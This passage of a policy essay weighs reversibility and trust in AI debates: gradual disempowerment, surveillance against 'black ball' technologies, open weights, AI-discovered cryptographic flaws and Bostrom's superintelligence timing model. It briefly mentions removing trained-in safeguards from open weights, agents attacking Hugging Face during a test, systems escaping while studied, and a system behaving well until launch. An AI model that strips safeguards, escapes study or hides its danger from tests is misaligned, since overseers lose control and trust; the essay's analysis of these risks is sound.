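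A more damaging objection is that the mechanism explains how a regime would keep power but not how it would gain it. Finnveden and colleagues start from a regime that already dominates the world, or from an agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers. They argue only that lock-in is feasible and say little about how likely it is. The philosopher William MacAskill lists more routes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He thinks people are fairly likely to develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, but he is "not very confident" that the events themselves will occur.

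Nobody would have to plan for permanent lock-in, though. A regime could first secure itself for a few decades, then extend that to a few centuries as its technology improved. Each extension would be small, and lock-in might not happen on any particular day.

### Losing control a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control in which nobody seizes power and no AI system plots against people. It argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well at present because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions can't function without human work. If AI does that work, the institutions will no longer need people, and voting and buying will have less influence over them.

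A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. A state that relies on human police and soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. In oil-rich states, rulers who don't need to tax their citizens have less reason to listen to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the profits of AI companies to have a similar effect. Elections might continue, but AI systems would draft the laws, interpret them and run the offices that apply them, until even politicians could hardly follow what the government was doing.

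People might not notice that they were losing influence over the economy, because they could be getting richer. Workers have received about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century. Even if that share fell towards zero, many people could live well on investments or government payments while losing their say over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

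The process could begin before AI can work by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with colleagues who use AI assistants. Those colleagues might be more productive, but their work might reflect different values from the work of people who don't use AI. A worker can stop using a chatbot at any time, but may then lose the job to someone who keeps using one.

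Some obvious remedies make the problem worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens lose the leverage they had when the state needed their taxes, and the state gains leverage over them because they need its payments. Direct limits on AI reduce output, so the firms and countries that ignore them gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

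No single step in this scenario causes lock-in by itself, so checking each decision for reversibility can miss the danger. Suppose that every year AI takes over 5 percent of the work people still do for the state. Citizens notice the danger when their share of the work falls below 60 percent, and they can force a change of policy only while it is at least 50 percent. The table compares this pace with one half as fast.

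| Human work that AI takes over each year | Citizens notice | Citizens lose their leverage | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 years |
| 2.5% | Year 21 | Year 28 | 7 years |

If citizens need five years to organise, they succeed only at the slower pace. They could have reversed any one year's change with little difficulty. Here slower adoption makes the mistake correctable, which fits the assumption behind the reversibility claim.

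Lock-in requires more than a temporary loss of leverage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to restore it. Citizens who lost their leverage in year 14 might regain it if, for example, a cyberattack disabled the state's AI systems and the state needed human workers again. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people could lose influence, but their case that people could never regain it is more speculative because it relies on AI police that can predict and suppress any revolt.

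### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let any of this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that accounts like Kulveit's include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike to demand protection from AI. The workers whom AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the loom-breakers were. The European Union has strong worker protections, while in China the Communist Party controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore expects the future to branch and some trends to reverse.

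Resistance can fail, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that employers will stop needing them. So resistance probably has to come early, while people still have jobs.

The objection that countries differ is harder for Kulveit and colleagues to answer. If one large country kept its people in work and in charge of their government, others could copy it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such a country would fall behind those that had handed more over to AI. Whether it would depends on how much output a country gives up by keeping people involved, which neither paper estimates.

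### Toner's two worries

Toner worries about lock-in from both directions. Her 2025 essay applies Postrel's distinction between dynamism and stasis to AI, and she finds stasis in several proposals besides the 2023 push for licences. Many people in AI safety have long assumed that having fewer leading AI projects is better, because a few projects could coordinate more easily and governments could watch them more closely. Some want nonproliferation, and others ask for a "theory of victory". Most answers Toner has heard involve a single project building AGI, and people usually put off the question of what happens after that project wins.

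She considers the dangers real, and her list of threats to a dynamic future includes AI systems taking over, people using AI to take and keep power, and humanity gradually losing the ability to steer its own course. To include these, she has to make explicit what Postrel left implicit, that dynamism requires human agency. An economy full of inventive AI systems wouldn't count as dynamic if people were dead or powerless. But she is just as firm about how to respond to these threats: "if we handle them by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded."

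Toner admits she doesn't really have solutions. The policies she likes include transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and technologies that defend against other technologies. She also values open models, with some precautionary friction before companies release the most advanced ones. Most of these measures spread information or ability without giving anyone new authority over everyone else, so they are fairly safe if governments are the main danger. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, these measures are far too weak, because an audit can't stop a company from building a system that nobody understands.

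### A safeguard that might be permanent

Toner's prime example of stasist thinking is the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2019. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial and some have been mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries.

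According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen (2023) quotes the three features of that condition in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. States can't reliably stop small groups from doing things nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have such diverse motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

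Bostrom thinks the general solution is very effective policing and strong global governance. For some black balls, that would mean "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", a phrase Toner quotes. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world economic output.

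Once somebody draws a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys civilization, it may be too late to start building a surveillance system. The system would take years to build, and a blogger could turn a published laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

Such a system is very close to the one a regime would need to stay in power for a million years. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could help despots suppress rebellions, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system. He argues only that the hypothesis is one reason to build it, and leaves open whether anyone should on balance.

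Toner complains that people in AI safety fixate on solutions to black balls (technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them) without caring how bad those solutions would be if no black balls exist. She suspects that many dangerous technologies are really grey, meaning that the risk depends on how society handles them. Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis more seriously, though he considers it an open question. He thinks much of the argument about existential risk depends on whether people believe the world is vulnerable or friendly. He wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions "without irreversibly exposing us to catastrophic danger", but admits that he struggles to see how.

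### Two options that may exclude each other

A recent proposal for controlling AI chips shows how the same measure can look reversible to one side and irreversible to the other. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, should they ever want to. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse, and four as reversible. The first group includes better training methods that let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips.

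Nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return are, so Barnett advises governments to act early. They should track AI chips, keep chip production in the hands of a few suppliers, and discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could still rent computing power over the internet. These measures would not halt AI, and he expects them to cost relatively little now. Like the regulator in Sunstein's rule for irreversible harm, he wants to pay now to keep choices open later.

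A dynamist could agree that the spread of chips is nearly irreversible and welcome it for that reason. No government can quietly take away all the powerful chips if thousands of people own them. But if a few companies own nearly all of them and the government knows where each one is, whoever controls the government would find lock-in much easier. Barnett's 15 dangers don't include a government that misuses its control over chips. He also rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their wealth to gain political power and then use that power to become wealthier. Preserving the ability to restrain AI may therefore weaken protection against abuse by whoever has that ability.

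Efforts to prevent lock-in can run into the same difficulty. Overcoming Bias notes that MacAskill, who fears that one culture's values will become permanent, wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while. That power would have to be willing to let change resume.

### Reversibility or trust?

Both readings of this dispute are plausible, and an example helps separate them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will draw a black ball, and a surveillance system would prevent 80 percent of the resulting catastrophes. The system could also lead to a permanent tyranny, which everyone considers equally bad. The system is then worth building only if the chance of permanent tyranny is below 8 percent. That chance is the probability that officials abuse the system, multiplied by the probability that nobody can then undo the abuse.

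| Person | Officials abuse the system | Nobody can undo the abuse | Permanent tyranny | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who trusts courts and voters to stop abuse | 40% | 5% | 2% | Yes |
| Ben, who trusts officials | 4% | 50% | 2% | Yes |
| Cara, who trusts neither | 40% | 50% | 20% | No |

Cara and Ana disagree about reversibility. They expect the same amount of abuse, but Ana thinks people could correct it. Cara and Ben agree on how hard abuse would be to undo, but disagree about how much to trust officials.

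The best argument that the dispute is about reversibility is that both sides use it as their standard. Barnett wants to preserve the ability to stop AI, and Toner wants to preserve people's ability to experiment and adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor object to expanded government powers partly because they expect those powers to be permanent. If this reading is right, many opponents should accept a power that lapses unless legislators renew it, or one that needs the consent of several independent bodies. Anyone who rejected even a two-year licensing scheme that was certain to end would be objecting to something other than permanence.

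The best argument for the trust reading is that hardly anyone objects to permanence in itself. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to make some basic human rights permanent. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", in which advanced AI gives liberal democracy a lasting advantage. It objects that the word "eternal" closes off a political contest that he elsewhere treats as real and ongoing. Someone who would welcome permanent democracy but dread permanent dictatorship considers both irreversible, so their preference depends on who ends up in charge and what those in power value.

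Trust also affects Cara's disagreement with Ana. With a surveillance system, the people who would have to stop the abuse may benefit from it. Ana's 5 percent is a prediction about whether courts would rule against the government and whether the government would obey.

On balance, trust explains more of this dispute than the reversibility claim does. Two people could agree on how correctable AI mistakes are and still disagree about surveillance or chip controls because only one of them trusts the government. Widening the reversibility claim to cover mistakes by whoever controls AI would explain Cara's disagreement with Ana, but only by counting their different levels of trust in courts and voters as beliefs about reversibility. It would still not explain Cara's disagreement with Ben.

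## Open model weights and cryptographic findings that cannot be recalled

People who fear central control over AI often favour open weights, because no government or company can take a model back from everyone who has downloaded it. Many dynamists defend such releases. This counts against the reversibility claim, because if dynamists wanted speed only because mistakes are correctable, they should want a long wait before an irreversible release.

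### What a developer can still change

ChatGPT users send text to a model on computers OpenAI controls and never hold a copy of it. OpenAI can therefore replace the model within a day or so, as it did when an update led ChatGPT to flatter users. It can also choose which users get which abilities. In September 2026, the company said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that area at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

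Anyone with suitable computers can copy and run open weights. Their developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

| What the developer may want to do after finding a fault | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Possible only on the developer's own website |
| Retrain it | Reaches every user at once | Reaches users who choose the new version |
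| Block dangerous requests with a separate filter | Possible | Works only if the user keeps the filter running |
| Watch for attackers and suspend their accounts | Possible | Impossible |

Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. A user can remove these with further training. For one Chinese model that is good at hacking, this costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Filters and account checks are outside the weights, so an attacker who has the weights can run the model without them. If someone invents a much better safeguard next year, companies can add it to every model they host, but downloaded copies will have it only if their users choose to add it, which attackers won't do.

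### OpenAI's delay

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He wrote on X that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, less than four weeks later.

OpenAI released the models with a study by Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). To imitate what a skilled and well-funded attacker might do, the researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology tasks that could help someone create a threat, and let it browse the web while it worked. They also trained it on hacking exercises. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged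 to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It might let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did.

This case is close to a fair test of the reversibility claim. OpenAI had already released o3, the more capable model, to the public as a hosted product. It delayed a weaker open-weight model for extra tests because it could not withdraw that one after release. The possible harm was probably no greater, and the main difference was whether the release could be reversed. The comparison is imperfect because Altman also said that this kind of release was new for OpenAI, and companies tend to take more care with anything new. Permanence also led OpenAI only to test more carefully, and it went ahead once the tests suggested that the added danger was small.

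Wallace and colleagues could test only the attacks available in 2025. The weights will stay the same, but people will find better ways to train them and better software to use with them. Test results for open weights have to remain valid for as long as anyone keeps a copy, because the developer can't withdraw them as it could a hosted model.

### From monitoring to dependence

The US government has changed its mind about which open models to worry about. In 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence of risks, evaluate it and be ready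 to act.

This resembles Sunstein's advice to keep options open, but monitoring keeps only some of them open. Suppose officials need six months to show that an open model is dangerous, and developers publish a new one every two months. By the time they can act, the dangerous model and about three successors can no longer be recalled. Officials can still stop the next release, which is good enough if each model is slightly more dangerous than the last, but much too late if the first dangerous model does most of the damage.

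The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged American developers to publish open models. By November 2026, two House committees were worried about Chinese open models. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare these models to Huawei network equipment in a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Congress heard a warning about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairs' warning that if Chinese models take root, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

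Estimates for replacing a single AI model are shorter. The chairs write in their foreword that it can take "months of work". The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system would take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Finding all the models in use across the country may take longer than replacing them. Anyone can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer, so spending records are of little use for measuring how widely American companies use these models.

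DoorDash has lost some flexibility, but it could regain it with six months of work, so its choice is correctable by most standards. An attacker's copy of a model is different because the attacker doesn't want to give it up. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner are also worried about attackers using these models. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. Around the end of that month, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial firms. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Even if every company in America had replaced its Chinese models by then,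 the attacker would still have had the DeepSeek model.

The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to require a list of the AI models inside a product, which would make faults easier to trace. But they also want a national effort to build American open models. Nobody could recall those either, and an attacker could presumably remove their safeguards just as easily. The chairs therefore object to the Chinese models mainly because they don't trust the makers.

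### Defences of open release

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made three common arguments for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024): outsiders can examine the models and find their faults, open release keeps power from ending up with a few companies, and the risk of misuse should be judged by how much a model adds to what people can already find with a search engine.

The argument from scrutiny comes closest to denying irreversibility, though informed defenders don't claim that anyone can recall the file. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, is fairly sympathetic to open release, but it lists the inability to withdraw access among the features that set open models apart. A defender can argue instead that people can correct the harm. If an open bookkeeping model corrupted its users' accounts, thousands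 of outside programmers could look for the fault, and the users would be glad to install a fix. This works for accidents because the people harmed choose which version to run, but victims of deliberate misuse have no control over which version the attacker runs.

Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, which offers another way to correct the harm because defenders can repair their systems even though the attacker keeps the model. Programmers can often repair software in days, but a new vaccine takes months at best, so better defence offers less protection against a model that helps people make viruses.

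Someone who argues that open models add little risk is disputing the harm. Kapoor and colleagues call the risk beyond that from existing technology "marginal risk", and they found too little research to say how large it is. If it is close to zero, it hardly matters that the models can't be recalled, just as it hardly matters that a published street map can't be, even though burglars use it.

Even if this argument is right about each release, it can be wrong about their combined effect. Each open model becomes part of the public baseline against which people judge the next one. Suppose a government allows any release that adds no more than 5 percent to what attackers can do. Ten releases in a row that each add 5 percent would all pass, but together they would add 63 percent. If the models were hosted, companies could lower that total by withdrawing the most dangerous ones.

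A developer may also count only the harm done before somebody else publishes an equally capable model. The five months between Anthropic's restriction of Mythos and Zhipu's release suggest that this period can be short. This reasoning is sound if the rival would publish anyway, but if each developer publishes only because it expects the other to, both can be wrong to call the added risk small.

Zuckerberg became more cautious in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), where he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Published weights were just as permanent in 2024, so his estimate of the danger seems to have changed, though by 2025 Meta was also spending far more on AI and had commercial reasons to keep its best models to itself.

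Some people support open weights because they fear concentrated power. They can agree that published weights will help some criminals forever, and still think it would be worse if a few companies or one government controlled all capable AI. They see permanence as the benefit, because a release that a government could cancel would not protect anyone from that government. Better evidence about how hard misuse is to correct would change their minds only if it made misuse look worse than the abuse of power. This is the clearest failure of the reversibility claim in the debate over open weights, since both sides can agree on every step of how misuse could be corrected and still disagree about whether to publish.

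### Weaknesses in encryption

A published method for breaking encryption is as hard to recall as published model weights. But researchers can find such a method without publishing it, so a person can want the research to go fast and publication to go slowly.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other is on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted that month, thought this was the best possible time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because researchers could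 test the new cryptography before everyone relied on it.

More serious findings came when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, each testing their own company's unreleased models, discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The two companies restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, which is possible because they host the models.

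Publishing in July was as irreversible as publishing in December would have been. Anthropic was more cautious about the later findings because they could do far more damage.

### The request to pause

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, wanted to limit the research itself as well as keep its results secret. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied, and the companies' joint statement did not announce a pause. The NSA is also considering whether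 to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, supports the secrecy but not the slowdown. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if defenders need time to respond. She treats the speed of discovery as a separate question. She argues that cryptography gets much of its strength from decades of attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the principle that ciphers need to be tested by attacking them is an old one.

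Goldwasser and the NSA seem to agree that an attack can't be recalled once it is published, and both want to withhold such attacks for now. They also agree that people should adopt new encryption quickly. On December 2 the agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). They disagree only about the pace of research.

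Correctability may still play a part. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. If a secret finding is likely to leak, making the discovery may already be irreversible, and that alone gives an official who expects a leak a reason to slow research.

People also disagree about whether a pause achieves anything. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A person cited by Geo News said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a pause of more than three months could let a rival find the same weaknesses first. Someone who believes this can fear publication as much as the NSA does and still want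 research to continue.

Delay can also cause a permanent loss. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can decrypt it later, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). New encryption protects only the messages people send after they adopt it, so it can't protect a medical record that a foreign agency copied last year.

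Suppose a hospital's messages must stay secret for 10 years, and an adversary has been recording all of them for some time. If the adversary breaks the old encryption in year *z*, it can read any message the hospital sent with that encryption after year *z* − 10 while the message must still be secret. Suppose also that continued research would persuade the hospital to change to new encryption a year earlier, but might leak and help the adversary.

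| What happens | Hospital changes its encryption | Adversary can break the old encryption | Messages exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research pauses | Year 3 | Year 12 | 1 year's worth |
| Research continues in secret | Year 2 | Year 12 | None |
| Research continues and leaks | Year 2 | Year 9 | 3 years' worth |

In the last case, the exposed messages include a year's worth that the hospital sent before year 0, which no later decision can protect. Continuing the research exposes fewer messages on average if the chance of a leak is below 1 in 3. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent expects continuing to expose 0.6 years of messages and pausing to expose 1 year, so they will side with Goldwasser. At 50 percent, continuing would expose 1.5 years of messages on average, and the NSA's request makes sense.

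People's estimates of the chance of a leak depend partly on whether they believe a mistake can be contained, so the reversibility claim can explain disagreement about that chance, but not about how much the research helps defenders. If the hospital would change its encryption in year 3 whatever researchers found, continuing the research would have no benefit in this example, and pausing would always be at least as good. Goldwasser's case relies heavily on the opposite belief, that attacking ciphers teaches people how to build and choose better ones. Anthropic and OpenAI's response gives her some support, since after finding the weaknesses they moved the change to new encryption on their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

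Someone might accept the NSA's estimate of a leak and still not want the agency to see new findings first. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks other people's codes, so it may benefit if a weakness stays secret past the point when a warning would have helped defenders. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own discoveries if the government classified that work.

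## Bostrom's case for early superintelligence

Delay can do irreversible harm. A pause in code-breaking research can expose messages that nobody can make secret again, and delaying superintelligence may do worse, because people die while they wait for the medicine it could bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long people should wait. He accepts that a failed launch could kill everyone and that there would be no second attempt, but he still finds that launching soon is often better for people alive today. If reversibility alone divided cautious and dynamist views, Bostrom should want a long delay, because he thinks the mistake would be final.

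Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made, because humanity has no safe option. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and Bostrom replies that everyone alive will also die if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live several more months, with a slowly rising risk of a fatal attack. Surgery might kill the patient, but if it works it adds many years of better health. The patient may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for too long.

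### Launch now or never

His simplest model has only two options. If nobody ever launches superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If someone launches it today, there is a chance *x* that everyone dies at once. Otherwise, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. A person who faced only that risk would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

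(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

The limit is so high because the possible gain in life expectancy is so large. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. The limit also depends on how sure people are that the medicine will work. If a successful launch had a 10 percent chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise left life expectancy at 40, the limit would be 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, it would be 25 percent.

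### Waiting for a safer launch

People can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, research removes the same fraction *g* of the remaining risk every year. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) the rate of safety progress, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1400. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

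or immediately if this is negative.

The formula compares what people gain and lose by waiting a little longer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying that year, but they lose a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years, the risk is down to 19 percent. The gain from another year of waiting has then shrunk to about 2 points and the loss has grown to the same size, so people should launch.

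An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves so little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the first year lowers a 50 percent risk by half a point, which is less than the 1.25 points lost by waiting. If research removes 90 percent a year, the best wait is 1.7 years. For someone who starts at a 50 percent risk, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when research removes 7 or 8 percent a year.

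Someone who wants a pause of several decades therefore has to believe that the risk is very high and that research will reduce it slowly but steadily. The one exception is that if the risk is 99 percent and research can't reduce it at all, nobody should ever launch.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three ways. The first is a discount rate, which gives later years of life less weight. This favors a later launch, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, while the people who might die in a failed launch would lose years that are close. In the simplest model, where the choice is between launching now and never launching, a discount rate of 3 percent lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent.

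The second is quality of life. If each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now, people should launch earlier. This effect has a limit, because waiting also improves their chance of reaching that better life. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a person should still wait 3.6 years even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the improvement to begin soon. For the same risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good.

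The third is risk aversion, which delays the launch. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74. Doubling the total then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet.

The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online for discussion gives the waits below for a starting risk of 50 percent. Each column includes the changes from the columns to its left.

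| Risk removed each year | Basic model | With 3% discounting | With life twice as good | With risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

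The answers are stable when safety research is fast but vary widely when it is slow. With no progress, a 3 percent discount rate changes the advice from launching today to never launching. The waits in the last column also leave a good deal of danger. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, people launch when there is still a 21 percent chance that everyone will die.

### Reaching the capability, then pausing

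So far the model has assumed that safety research moves at a constant speed. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have built a system they could launch but haven't yet. Researchers, who until then could study only weaker systems, can now examine the real one under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail, and use its abilities to help with the research. Progress then slows again as they run out of easy problems.

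In one of his scenarios, AGI arrives in five years, and until then research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. Once developers have the system, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for one year and 5 percent a year for the next five. A starting risk of 50 percent would fall to 39 percent by the time AGI arrives, 27 percent about four months later, and 20 percent a year after that. Another year would remove only one more percentage point, so the best pause is 1.3 years.

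If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the same person should want it immediately, followed by the same pause. The launch would come five years sooner, but the risk would rise from 20 percent to 26 percent. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he doubts that anyone can change the arrival date much, because it depends on technical difficulty and competition.

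The best length for a pause also depends on death rates during it. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, someone who started at 20 percent in this scenario should pause for less than four months instead of nine. If a treatment for ageing arrived first and cut the death rate to the level expected after a successful launch, someone who started at 50 percent should pause for 6.3 years instead of 1.3. Faster medical research could therefore make a long delay acceptable to people who fear dying during it.

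Bostrom assumes a burst of safety progress, which is plausible. A more serious weakness is his assumption that the system itself can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test. If a system could escape while researchers were studying it, the pause would carry some of the risk it was supposed to remove, and reaching the capability sooner would bring that risk forward.

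### A plan that responds to tests

Unlike the models above, Bostrom's last model assumes that people don't know how dangerous their system is. When AGI arrives, its chance of causing a catastrophe could be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time.

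A single test can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one. If a system's risk is equally likely to be 5 or 80 percent, a pass lowers the chance that it is 80 percent from 50 to 17 percent, and a fail raises that chance to 94 percent. But if the two possible risks are 10 and 20 percent, a pass lowers the chance of the higher one only from 50 to 47 percent.

When tests are available, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, a system with a true risk of 1 percent on arrival would launch after 1.1 years on average, and one with a true risk of 99 percent after 5.5 years. Compared with the best fixed date, this policy lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another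 scenario, it leads people to launch about two years earlier, at a slightly higher risk.

This testing is the closest the paper comes to correction by trial and error, and it all happens before launch, as lab learning does in Gans's model. Bostrom notes that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. His model also leaves out the possibility that a dangerous system would deliberately behave well until launch.

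### How a pause can fail

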